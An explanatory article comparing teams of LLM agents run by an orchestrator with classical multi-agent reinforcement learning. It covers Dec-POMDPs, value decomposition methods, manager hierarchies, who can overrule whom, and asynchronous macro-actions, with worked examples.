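# How LLM-based multi-agent systems differ from classical multi-agent reinforcement learning

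## The two kinds of system and the claimed differences

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Engineers have long used such systems to steer groups of robots, manage traffic and play team games. Many engineers train the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. A newer kind of system consists of several instances of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These instances exchange text and use software tools to complete a task together.

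*Classical MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning) is reinforcement learning with several agents, usually a fixed set that choose their actions together at each time step. The newer kind of system, an *LLM agent team*, usually has an *orchestrator* agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

The comparison matters in practice because developers now want to train teams of LLM agents with reinforcement learning, and MARL is the obvious source of methods. Those methods may not work if they assume things that aren't true of LLM teams.

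### Classical MARL

Reinforcement learning with a single agent has four basic parts. For a warehouse robot that carries shelves to a packing station, the *state* is the full situation at one moment, meaning where the robot, the shelves and the obstacles are. The *actions* are what the robot can do, such as move north, south, east or west, or wait. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, perhaps 1 for a delivered shelf and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training runs the robot through the job many times and adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward on average. That total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

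With three robots on the floor, the next state depends on what all of them do. The standard model for this is a *Markov game*. Each agent has its own actions and policy, and the environment changes according to the *joint action*, the list of all agents' actions in one time step (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). If robot 1 moves east, robot 2 waits and robot 3 moves north, the joint action is (east, wait, north). Each agent also has its own reward, so a Markov game can model rivals as well as partners.

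The warehouse robots are partners, though, and each one's sensors reach only the squares around it. The model for that case is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple of nine parts:

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is a finite set of agents, here the three robots.
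- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution over the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. With five moves each, the robots have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is one number for the whole team, and this shared number is what makes the problem cooperative.
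- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, such as "the square ahead is clear" and "the square ahead is blocked".
- O is the observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the new state.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps until the task ends.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, made up of one local policy for each agent. No robot has access to the true state, so each local policy chooses actions based on the agent's history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. The probability of a joint action is then the product π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃). The robots act in a decentralised way in the sense that each robot's factor depends only on its own history, so robot 2's factor includes nothing that only robot 1 has observed.

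Problems of this form are hard even when they are small. Suppose each robot has five actions and two possible observations, and the task lasts three ticks. A robot can then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, so it has 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies. Three robots together have 78,125³, or about 480 trillion, joint policies. Amato states that finding the best solution to a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete in general, so in practice the computation can grow doubly exponentially. Researchers therefore settle for policies that agents learn from sampled experience.

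The most common way to learn them is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, a central algorithm improves the robots' separate policies using every robot's history, the joint action, the team reward and often the true state. Some methods train a central critic, a network that estimates how good a joint action is, while others learn a value for each agent and combine these into a value for the team. After training, each robot runs its own policy on its own history, without the central algorithm. Amato knows of no formal definition of the approach, and he includes any method that uses information in training that the agents will lack when they act.

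In one tick of the trained warehouse, robot 1 is carrying a shelf east towards a crossing, robot 3 is approaching the same crossing from the south, empty, and robot 2 is standing in an aisle behind another shelf. All three policies run at once, each on its own robot's history, and output (east, wait, wait). The simulator, or the real floor, moves to the next state, and each robot gets a new observation. Robot 3 waited without being ordered to, because in training the whole team lost a point whenever two robots collided, and its policy came to favour waiting when a loaded robot is near. On the next tick all three choose again, including robot 2, which may have nothing useful to do.

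### A team of LLM agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the *harness*, lets its output have effects. The harness supplies the model's prompts, tools, permissions and execution environment. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how a tool call works. The prompt describes the available tools, such as a web search or a calculator. To use one, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. An LLM agent repeats this loop until it produces a final answer or the harness stops it. The paper also lists other parts that developers commonly add, including a profile that states the agent's role and a memory that outlasts the model's context window, the limited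 stretch of text it can process at once.

One of the tools can start another agent. When the software developer Simon Willison reverse engineered Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, he found that it handed some research tasks to a "sub-agent" through a tool call. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) defines subagents as agents with their own context window, tools and instructions, run by a coordinator. The orchestrator writes a *brief*, an instruction for one part of the task. The harness starts a new model instance with that brief in its context, and the instance runs its own loop of tool calls. Its final text then goes back to the orchestrator, much as a search result would.

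Suppose a user asks for a comparison of ten battery makers and their plans for new factories. The orchestrator decides which facts the comparison needs and writes ten briefs, one per company, each asking for locations, capacities, opening dates and sources. Ten subagents start searching in parallel. The first report comes back after three minutes. Another takes twenty, because the company publishes its filings only in Korean. The fourth subagent to finish reports that its company has sold its factories to a firm that is not on the list, so the orchestrator creates an eleventh subagent to look into the buyer. By the time the eleventh subagent's report arrives, the orchestrator has converted the other figures to the same units and drafted most of the comparison.

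The example is invented, but similar products exist. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent in Anthropic's research tool analyses the user's request, plans a strategy and launches several specialised subagents that search in parallel.

Teams can also be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a command line and a file editor, and shared a code repository and a database with the other agents. The experimenters made one agent the lead, told it to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the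 other 999 to expect work from it. Through the database, an agent could reserve a task, leave notes for the others and record what it had completed. The harness also helped manage the team in a small way, by sending the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

These systems usually have an orchestrator, but they don't need one. Bădică and colleagues distinguish centralised control, in which a manager agent divides the work and combines the outputs, from decentralised control, in which agents interact as peers. They also include hybrids of the two. Zhang catalogues other arrangements, including debates that a resolver settles and trios of planner, executor and critic.

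Researchers disagree about whether all of these systems should be called "multi-agent". Bădică and colleagues discuss a complaint from within the older field of multi-agent systems that many LLM teams lack real autonomy and social interaction, and would be better described as "sophisticated distributed LLM applications". The battery example gives this complaint some support, because the subagents never interact and the orchestrator could treat each of them as a slow and unusually capable search tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a prompt and return a response, but currently struggle when they must deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

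### The contrast as its proponents draw it

*MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, first appeared April 2025) proposes a way to train teams of LLM agents by reinforcement learning. According to the paper, in traditional MARL "agents act synchronously with uniform decision weights", whereas LLM-based systems have hierarchical organisation and asynchronous execution. It also describes LLM agents as able to break a task into parts as they go, adapt the workflow to which steps depend on the results of others, and coordinate "in a decentralized yet goal-aligned manner".

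Most of the claimed differences match the two examples. The robots choose actions simultaneously at every time step, while the subagents finish at different times. The robots' division of labour is implicit in their policies, while the orchestrator wrote out the subagents' tasks in ten briefs and later added an eleventh.

The terms "uniform decision weights" and "decentralized" are less clear. Liao and colleagues do not define the first where they use it, and the Dec-POMDP as they present it contains no weights. They do say that its set of agents comes "without any order constraint", so the term most likely means that no agent ranks above or moves before another. "Decentralized" fits teams of peers better than it fits the usual LLM agent team. A team with an orchestrator is a clear example of centralised control in the scheme of Bădică and colleagues, and it is hard to see how one team could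 be both hierarchical and decentralised unless different parts of its work follow different patterns.

Later in the same work, Liao and colleagues list six differences in a table. Zhang, writing in May 2026, lists seven. The lists overlap, and together they cover eight points.

| Aspect | Classical MARL | LLM agent team | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | All agents act together at each step | Agents act at different times, and some need others' results first; a run can last hours | Liao and colleagues; Zhang |
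| Actions | A small set | Text, tool calls, the creation of subagents | Liao and colleagues; Zhang |
| Size and organisation | Fixed | Can change during the task | Liao and colleagues; Zhang |
| Identity and make-up | An index number; agents differ in parameters | A role in the prompt; agents also differ in tools and in input and output formats | Liao and colleagues; Zhang |
| Observations | A fixed form | Long text of varying length, partly summarised | Zhang |
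| Communication | A small discrete or continuous channel | Free-form language | Zhang |
| What training must preserve | Nothing beyond the task | The model's general language ability | Liao and colleagues |
| What can receive credit for a result | Actions and agents | Also messages, tool calls, roles and the orchestrator's decisions | Zhang |

Some of the eight points have little to do with teams. A single LLM agent already acts by producing text, reads long documents and must keep its command of language while it trains. Liao and colleagues in effect concede this, because they also list the huge action space and the need to keep original abilities when they compare ordinary reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a single language model. The points that do concern teams are timing, size and organisation, roles, communication and credit. Zhang considers credit the most important structural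 difference.

The evidence for these points is also uneven. Agents in LLM teams can be seen finishing at different times in almost any deployed system. In Zhang's account, the claim that a team can learn how many agents to use rests mainly on one disclosed case, the Kimi K2.5 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its developers trained an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents. Zhang found public descriptions of parallel agents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but no disclosure of whether their coordination was trained with reinforcement learning.

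Neither list includes a more basic difference, which is that classical MARL is a way of learning, while an LLM agent team is a way of organising running software, and its agents may never have been trained together. Amato makes this point about several of the best-known LLM frameworks, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, whose agents share all their information, do not learn or optimise a return, and interact through a protocol that people designed by hand. Some apparent differences in how the two kinds of system coordinate may therefore be differences between learning to coordinate and following instructions to do so.

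Both sides of the table have exceptions, too. Amato's survey of MARL includes methods in which a manager agent sends subgoals to workers, one of them from 2019, and others in which agents choose extended actions that end at different times. He also reports that Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled cooperation among LLMs as an ordinary Dec-POMDP, where an observation is the prompt an agent receives, an action is its complete response, and the horizon is the limit on the number of turns. On the LLM side, the teams that Liao and colleagues used in their own experiments were fixed workflows of two to four agents, and in the Fermat experiment people, not the lead, set the number of agents at 1,000.

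The contrast is between a typical way of doing MARL and a typical way of building an LLM agent team. Each claimed difference needs to be tested against less typical systems, starting with the claim that no agent in classical MARL has more authority than another.

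## Who decides: agents of equal standing and hierarchies

Liao and colleagues attribute "uniform decision weights" to traditional MARL, which could mean at least three things: every agent counts equally in the estimate of the team's performance, all agents use the same neural network parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or no agent has authority over another. A method can have any of these properties without the others, and only the third concerns who decides.

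### Equal terms in the team's value

Some MARL methods contain a sum in which every agent has the same weight. The best known is the value decomposition network (VDN), which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* to help agents that all learn from one team reward. They give the example of two footballers who learn only from the team's goals. Once one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots tend to make the team's results worse, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

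In a VDN, each agent has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its possible actions aᵢ, given its own history hᵢ. The estimate for the team is the plain sum:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Q_tot is the team's expected total discounted reward if it takes the joint action a now and follows its policies afterwards.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose that two warehouse robots serve separate packing stations, and that the team reward at each step is the number of shelves that reach station 1 plus the number that reach station 2, or r = r₁ + r₂. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

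E[Σ γᵗ r] = E[Σ γᵗ r₁] + E[Σ γᵗ r₂]

and the team's value splits exactly into one part per robot. Each part can still depend on both robots, because robot 2 might block robot 1's aisle. VDN ignores most of that dependence and estimates robot 1's part from robot 1's own history and action, which makes the sum an approximation in most tasks. Training never uses a separate reward for each robot. It compares Q_tot with the team reward that actually followed, plus the estimated value of the next situation, and passes the error back through the sum to every network at equal strength.

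Because the terms of the sum are separate, the best joint action is the one in which each robot picks its own highest-valued action. As Sunehag and colleagues note, the robots then choose as a "central arbiter" maximising the sum would, without needing one.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, showed that this advantage does not require equal terms. Their method, also called QMIX, feeds the agents' values into a mixing network, which outputs Q_tot. The one restriction is that Q_tot must never fall when a single agent's value rises:

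∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX satisfies this condition by keeping every weight in the mixing network at zero or above. Separate small networks compute those weights from the true state, so each agent's influence can vary from state to state.

Suppose robot 1's chosen action has a value of 3 and robot 2's has a value of 4. VDN gives the team 3 + 4 = 7. If robot 1 has a weight of 2 in this state and robot 2 has a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. If robot 1 finds an action worth 5, the totals rise to 9 and 12, so it should switch to that action under either formula. But if robot 2 had a weight of −0.5, it would lower the team's weighted total whenever it picked the action that looked best by its own estimate.

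The weights affect learning. If robot 1 has a weight of 2 and robot 2 has a weight of 0.5, an error in the team's estimate reaches robot 1's network four times as strongly as robot 2's.

A full mixing network can also make one agent's value matter more when another's is high, which a weighted sum cannot do. Rashid and colleagues tested this with a small game in which agent 1 first chooses between two tables of rewards. In the safe table, every pair of actions earns 7. In the risky table, the agents earn 8 if both then choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. These rewards are unrelated to the robots' totals. No plain sum of the agents' values can reproduce 0, 1, 1 and 8. The closest fit by least squares is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so the risky table's best outcome appears to be worth less than the safe table's 7. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that outcome, chose the safe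 table and earned 7, while QMIX learned 8.00 and earned 8. A QMIX variant limited to a weighted sum, with weights that depended on the state, learned 6.58 and also preferred the safe table, so unequal weights alone were not enough.

The same researchers compared the methods in StarCraft II battles, where each agent controlled one unit. VDN matched QMIX with a squad of eight identical marines. It fell behind with mixed units, and on two of the mixed-unit maps it did worse than the simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

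None of this gives one agent power over another. The mixing network is used only in training. When the robots act, each picks the action to which its own network assigns the highest value, and a robot with a weight of 2 cannot veto the choice of a robot with a weight of 0.5.

### Shared parameters

Agents in VDN may or may not share parameters, and Amato treats this choice as independent of VDN's main idea. Sunehag and colleagues tried VDN with and without sharing. If all agents run the same network, swapping two agents' histories swaps their behaviour, a property they call agent invariance. Because a team may need specialists, they also tested adding a role label to each agent's observation, so that agents with different roles could behave differently while sharing parameters.

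Liao and colleagues criticise MAPPO, a widely used MARL method, for assuming that all agents share parameters. But they trained their own LLM teams both with and without sharing, so parameter sharing does not distinguish LLM teams from classical MARL. If anything, LLM teams are often more uniform in their parameters. When every subagent is an instance of the same model, the agents differ only in the text and tools they receive, and a role in the prompt serves the same purpose as Sunehag and colleagues' role label.

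Agents' values count equally toward the team's value in VDN but not in QMIX, and both methods can work with or without shared parameters. Neither gives any agent authority over another. "Uniform decision weights" describes a large part of MARL only if it means this absence of authority, though several older systems do give some agents authority over others.

### Managers in older MARL

Agents without a superior have trouble when the right action for each depends on what another does at the same moment. If two loaded robots reach a crossing together, either may go first as long as the other waits. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot represent such cases perfectly, because whether "go" or "wait" is better for one robot depends on what the other does. A manager could decide which robot goes first.

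The groundwork for such managers came from research on single agents. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an *option* as a course of action with a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option of opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It can start only where there is a door, and it stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option and normally picks again only when that option ends, after one step or many. Sutton and colleagues also showed that the agent can do better than planned by interrupting options partway. Both levels belong to the same agent, however, so no agent manages another.

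*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) applies this approach to teams. In one of its simulations, two robots carry trash from two cans in an office to a dump. The designer gives both robots the same breakdown of the job into subtasks, such as collecting the trash from can 1, and of those subtasks into steps, such as navigating to the dump. At the top level, the robots learn values for combinations of subtasks, for example how good it is for robot 1 to empty can 1 while robot 2 empties can 2. Below that level, each robot ignores the other. When a robot finishes a subtask, it chooses its next one based on what the other is doing.

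The trained robots took one can each. In a larger simulation with four automated vehicles in a factory, the method also beat common industrial scheduling rules such as "first come first serve". But the hierarchy in this work consists of tasks, and no robot could give another an order. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan deliberately kept decisions decentralised.

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) puts one agent, the manager, in charge of the others, the workers. Only the manager receives the reward for the task itself. It sends each worker a message that names a goal, and the designers write a mapping that turns the message into a reward for the worker. If the manager names the red landmark, the worker earns more the closer it gets to that landmark, even if the team needs it elsewhere. The manager therefore has to learn which goals to set.

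In the first experiment, the manager could see which of 12 landmarks was the target but could not move, so it set goals for a worker that could move but did not know the target. The manager had to keep each goal for 8 steps of a 25-step episode, so it chose only three or four times per episode. For the first 10,000 episodes, only the worker learned, while the untrained manager set goals roughly at random. After 100,000 episodes, the team's average reward was −7.79, where values nearer zero are better. MADDPG, a MARL method with central critics and no manager, reached −15.96. A policy of moving to the middle of the landmarks scored −19.56.

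The hierarchy's advantage over MADDPG grew with the size of the problem. With three landmarks, the two methods were about equal. With ten workers and six landmarks, the hierarchy scored −8.96 and MADDPG scored −19.80, slightly worse than agents would score by moving to the middle. When the manager could change its mind at every step, its team did only about as well as MADDPG in the 12-landmark task, so much of the benefit came from holding goals steady rather than from authority alone.

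Ahilan and Dayan also trained a manager with one fast worker and two slower ones. When one target was far away and two were near, the manager sent the fast worker to the far one every time. People expect an orchestrator to do much the same, giving each part of a task to the agent best suited to it.

None of this required a new formal model, because a goal message is an action by the manager. As Ahilan and Dayan point out, the arrangement is therefore consistent with a partially observable Markov game. They also mention a 2017 system in which a "meta-controller" organises communication between pairs of agents. *HAVEN*, by Xu, Bai and colleagues, combines a hierarchy with value decomposition, the family of methods that includes VDN and QMIX. CommNet, a MARL system from 2016, has a trainable controller that maps the agents' views of the state to their policies, and Liao and colleagues suggest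 that an "orchestra agent" can play a similar part in an LLM team.

Agents of equal standing are therefore common in classical MARL without being part of its definition.

### What an orchestrator can do

The orchestrator of an LLM agent team can have much wider powers than the managers in these older systems. In the comparison of battery makers, it could:

- create an agent, as it did when the fourth company turned out to have sold its factories
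- write the brief, which sets the goal, the limits and the form of the report
- grant or withhold tools, for instance by allowing web searches but no changes to files
- choose the context, such as whether the eleventh subagent gets the whole report on the sale or only the buyer's name
- combine the reports, and decide which of two conflicting figures reaches the user
- stop a subagent that is taking too long, or declare the whole task finished.

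How many of these powers an orchestrator has depends on its harness. Zhang notes that Claude Code comes with subagents for exploring and planning and lets users define others, so an orchestrator there can choose an existing worker instead of designing one. Zhang splits the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create agents, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. In most teams that decision probably depends on the prompt, the model's general judgement and limits that people set in the harness.

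The harness can enforce some of an orchestrator's powers. A subagent without a file-editing tool cannot edit files, and it cannot use a report that never enters its context. A brief gives weaker control because it relies on the underlying model's training to follow instructions, and the subagent may still misread it or drift from it. In Ahilan and Dayan's system, the manager's message determined most of the worker's reward, so training pushed the worker towards the goal the manager had named. An orchestrator usually cannot shape a subagent's training this way, since it sends text to a model that has already finished training.

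An orchestrator can change things that a Dec-POMDP fixes in advance. It can create new agents, change what an agent can do by granting it a tool, and control much of what the agent observes by choosing its context. The manager in the landmark experiment could not create workers or change what they could do, and it controlled only one message in what a worker observed. The rest came from the environment.

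The biggest novelty is that orchestrators give instructions in free text to agents created for the purpose. The landmark manager had 12 goals to choose from, and its worker had practised reaching them before the manager began to learn. An orchestrator can ask a new subagent whether the buyer of the battery factories intends to keep them open. Nobody has to list that goal in advance, and the subagent can start work on it without practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a 200-token brief could be any of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, although nearly all of them are gibberish.

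This flexibility makes messages less precise. Under the designers' mapping, the message for landmark 7 has exactly one meaning, but "Find the company's factories" doesn't specify whether a half-owned plant counts. Ten subagents may interpret it differently without telling the orchestrator.

The rest of the arrangement is older. Ahilan and Dayan's manager had information about the task that its workers lacked, assigned goals by ability and kept them fixed for several steps. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Ahilan and Dayan when defining hierarchical structure for LLM agents. It also counts Stackelberg games as hierarchies. In these models from economics, a leader moves first and followers respond.

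### Who can overrule whom

A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. It limits who can overrule whom but does not fully determine it, because an agent at the centre might only forward messages. The table shows who usually has authority in five common topologies.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Each subagent with the orchestrator only | The orchestrator can reject or rewrite any report; subagents cannot overrule it or one another |
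| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | Each agent can change what it receives, so the last one has the final word |
| Mesh | Any agent with any other | Nobody, unless the team adds a rule such as a vote |
| Hybrid | Subagents with the orchestrator, and some with one another | The orchestrator can overrule everyone, but peers can settle matters that it never hears about |
| Multi-level | Each agent with the one above it and those below it | Each agent can overrule those below it |

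The battery team is organised as a star, and so is the most common kind of LLM agent team. In Zhang's collection, 18 works use centralised orchestration, 13 use hierarchical orchestration and 8 use debate. Zhang chose the works for their relevance to training, so the counts are only a rough guide to what developers use.

The last agent in a chain has less control than its position suggests. Suppose one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it. The reviewer can change any line, but if it sees only the code, it may not notice that the plan left out half of what the user wanted. Many teams therefore let later agents send work back to earlier ones. In the teams of planner, executor and critic that Zhang describes, the critic does this. If it can return work without limit, it has the most control in the team.

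Agents in a mesh need a rule for settling disagreements, and that rule can reintroduce authority. A majority vote gives each agent's answer the same weight. Han and colleagues describe discussions that continue until the agents involved accept the result, which effectively gives each of them a veto. If a separate resolver picks the winner of a debate, as in the committees that Zhang lists, it can overrule all the agents. Han and colleagues add that agents of equal standing need not share a goal. Some teams deliberately make them argue for opposing positions.

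The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was a hybrid, because its agents could claim tasks from the shared database as well as receive them from the lead. The lead's authority came at least partly from the other agents' prompts. In a team of this size, two agents can agree on a change to their shared work through notes that the lead never reads. Han and colleagues describe another kind of hybrid, in which an agent with a difficult part of the task sets up its own smaller team, with or without a leader.

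Repeating that step produces a multi-level team, in which subagents create further subagents. Ahilan and Dayan's design allowed several levels of managers, and even workers with more than one manager, although their experiments used two levels and a single manager. They ruled out circular chains of command because these could create a harmful feedback loop in the rewards. A related problem arises in LLM teams when two orchestrators give the same subagent conflicting instructions. The subagent then has to decide which to follow, unless the harness ranks them.

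A deeper hierarchy also weakens the top agent's authority. The top agent can reject whatever a middle-level orchestrator sends up, but it usually receives only that orchestrator's summary. If the orchestrator has discarded a correct report from below, the top agent may never learn of the report and so be unable to reinstate it.

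## When agents act: shared time steps and asynchronous execution

Liao and colleagues also call traditional MARL synchronous and LLM teams asynchronous. The basic Dec-POMDP is synchronous, but MARL researchers have extended it in ways that let agents choose actions at different times.

### The shared clock

In every time step of a Dec-POMDP, each agent chooses an action, the environment changes state once and the team receives one reward. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that a designer can make the step longer or shorter, but its length must be the same for all agents. A warehouse robot that needs a minute to cross the floor makes 60 choices with one-second steps and six with ten-second steps, but with the longer steps it may hit an obstacle before its next choice.

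With a shared clock, all actions start and end together, so the transition and reward functions depend only on the current state and one joint action. This keeps the mathematics simple, but even an idle agent must choose an action at every time step.

Simulators only imitate this simultaneity, because their code usually updates one agent at a time. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for MARL, gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, trying to enter the same square. If the code processes Alice first, she gets the square, and Bob has acted on an outdated observation. The outcome depends on the order in which the code processes the agents, which programmers call a race condition. Terry and colleagues found such a bug in a popular set of environments for studying how agents manage shared resources.

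The order of events within a tick can also affect learning. In another environment they examined, eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. The code moved the evaders after the pursuers but before checking for captures, so an evader could slip away from pursuers that had already surrounded it. Swapping two lines of code fixed this and raised the trained pursuers' expected reward by up to 22%.

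### Three meanings of "asynchronous"

People call agents asynchronous when they take turns, when one needs another's output, or when they run at the same time and finish at different times. Only the last case conflicts with a shared clock.

Chess players take turns, and a simultaneous model can represent this by having the waiting player submit a dummy action. Terry and colleagues find that awkward and propose a model in which agents observe and act one after another, and the environment takes its own turn. They also prove that every game in their model has an equivalent with simultaneous steps, and vice versa. Turn-taking can therefore make software clearer, but it doesn't take a system beyond what the standard models can represent.

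Liao and colleagues illustrate asynchrony with a coding team in which one agent writes the prototype of a function and another refines it. The second agent cannot start until there is a prototype, so the example shows a fixed order with no overlap in time. Some MARL methods also have this kind of order. In the Multi-Agent Transformer, which Liao and colleagues build on, agents decide one by one, each taking account of the decisions before it, and then all act at once. Liao and colleagues compare this to footballers who state their plans in turn at halftime and then carry them out together. Their own training method also treats a team's work as a sequence of decisions. It can represent which agent needs another's output, but the sequence alone doesn't show how long each agent takes.

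The subagents that researched battery makers started together, but one reported after three minutes and another after twenty. A model with fixed-length time steps can represent both only if it lets one action last for many steps.

### Actions of different lengths

Classical MARL had asynchronous models well before LLM teams existed. In Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's 2004 work, each trash-collecting robot chose a new subtask when it finished its last one. Many later hierarchies had more rigid timing. Ahilan and Dayan's manager, for example, kept every goal for exactly eight steps. Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022) observe in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that hierarchical methods typically assume all agents' high-level decisions last equally long.

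Amato and colleagues remove that assumption in a model they call the MacDec-POMDP. It gives each agent a set of *macro-actions*, such as "go to the room on the left" or "push this box to the wall". Each macro-action is an option in Sutton and colleagues' sense, with its own policy and stopping rule. The underlying model is still an ordinary Dec-POMDP, and each agent's macro-action determines its low-level action at every time step. But an agent makes a new high-level choice only when its current macro-action ends. It then also receives a macro-observation, which could be as brief as the fact that it has reached the room.

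With two agents, each tick can end in four ways. Suppose that at a given tick, agent 1's macro-action stops with probability β₁ = 0.5 and agent 2's with probability β₂ = 0.2.

- Both stop, with probability β₁β₂ = 0.1, and both agents choose again.
- Only agent 1 stops, with probability β₁(1 − β₂) = 0.4, and only agent 1 chooses.
- Only agent 2 stops, with probability (1 − β₁)β₂ = 0.1, and only agent 2 chooses.
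- Neither stops, with probability (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) = 0.4, and both carry on.

The value of the team's policy is the expected reward for this tick plus the expected value of what follows, averaged over these four cases. An agent that chooses while its partner is still busy must estimate how far along the partner is, which it can do using what it knows about the partner's macro-actions.

Learning raises a further problem, because a macro-action may collect rewards over many ticks before anyone can judge it. Xiao and colleagues add up the discounted team rewards over the τ ticks that the macro-action lasts:

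rᶜ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)

They then compare the result with what the agent expected when it started:

rᶜ + γ^τ V(h′) − V(h)

V(h) is the estimated value of the agent's situation when the macro-action starts, and V(h′) is the estimated value when it ends. A positive result makes the agent more likely to choose that macro-action again. Suppose γ = 0.9, V(h) = 4, V(h′) = 5, and the team earns a reward of 1 in the second tick and nothing in the others. If the macro-action lasts three ticks, the result is 0.9 + 0.729 × 5 − 4 = 0.545. If it lasts six, the result is 0.9 + 0.5314 × 5 − 4 ≈ −0.443. The agent therefore learns to prefer the faster way to the same end, even without an explicit penalty for slowness.

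Centralised training makes this harder, since the joint action no longer ends at a single moment. Suppose it is defined to end whenever any agent finishes. If robot 1 makes a 20-tick trip while robot 2 finishes a job every three ticks, a shared critic's reward total then covers at most three ticks of robot 1's trip. Xiao and colleagues instead gave each agent its own critic, which still used central information but counted reward until that agent's own macro-action ended.

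They tested both designs in simulated warehouses, where a robot arm passes tools to mobile robots that carry them to human workers. The two did equally well in the smallest warehouse. In larger ones the shared critic did much worse, and in one it did worse than agents that learned with no central information. They also ran policies trained with separate critics on three real robots. The arm handed each tool to whichever mobile robot arrived first, and it looked for the next tool when no robot was waiting.

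A related model, the decentralised partially observable semi-Markov decision process, explicitly includes the duration of each macro-action. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (2015) introduced it. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (2023) applies it to robots that map an unknown space. Each robot can request data from the others and choose its next destination as soon as it reaches the current one, so a robot that goes offline doesn't delay the rest.

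The battery team partly fits this scheme. Each brief could count as a macro-action that ends with a report, and a tick could be one second. Different finishing times alone therefore do not distinguish LLM teams from classical MARL. However, designers of these robot systems fix the agents in advance, and normally the macro-actions too, while an orchestrator writes new briefs and creates new agents during the task.

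### The event loop of an LLM agent team

An LLM team has no built-in time step. A language model computes only when the harness calls it, so the team advances from one event to the next. Once the subagents are running, the orchestrator's next event is usually a report. The harness either calls the orchestrator's model after every report or stores the reports until the whole batch has arrived. In the battery example, the orchestrator responded to each report separately. Suppose the fourth subagent reported after six minutes that its assigned company had sold its factories, and the extra subagent then took 16 minutes to look into the buyer. The extra subagent's report would arrive at minute 22. If the harness had waited for the whole batch, the extra subagent could not have started until the slowest of the ten finished at minute 20, and its report would have arrived at minute 36.

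In both designs, a subagent's information may become outdated while it works. The ten briefs in the example went out before anyone knew about the sale. A subagent comparing its own company with the seller will keep using the old figures unless the orchestrator can send it a correction, and many subagents read their brief only at the start.

Agents that change shared files can also make conflicting edits. For example, if two coding agents read the same version of a program, one might rename a function while the other adds a call to its old name. Each edit works alone, but together they break the program. This resembles Alice and Bob's race condition, except that the period in which an observation can go out of date lasts minutes instead of a fraction of a tick. Agents that claim tasks in a shared database, as they did in the Fermat experiment, are less likely to do the same job, but they can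 still make incompatible changes while doing different jobs.

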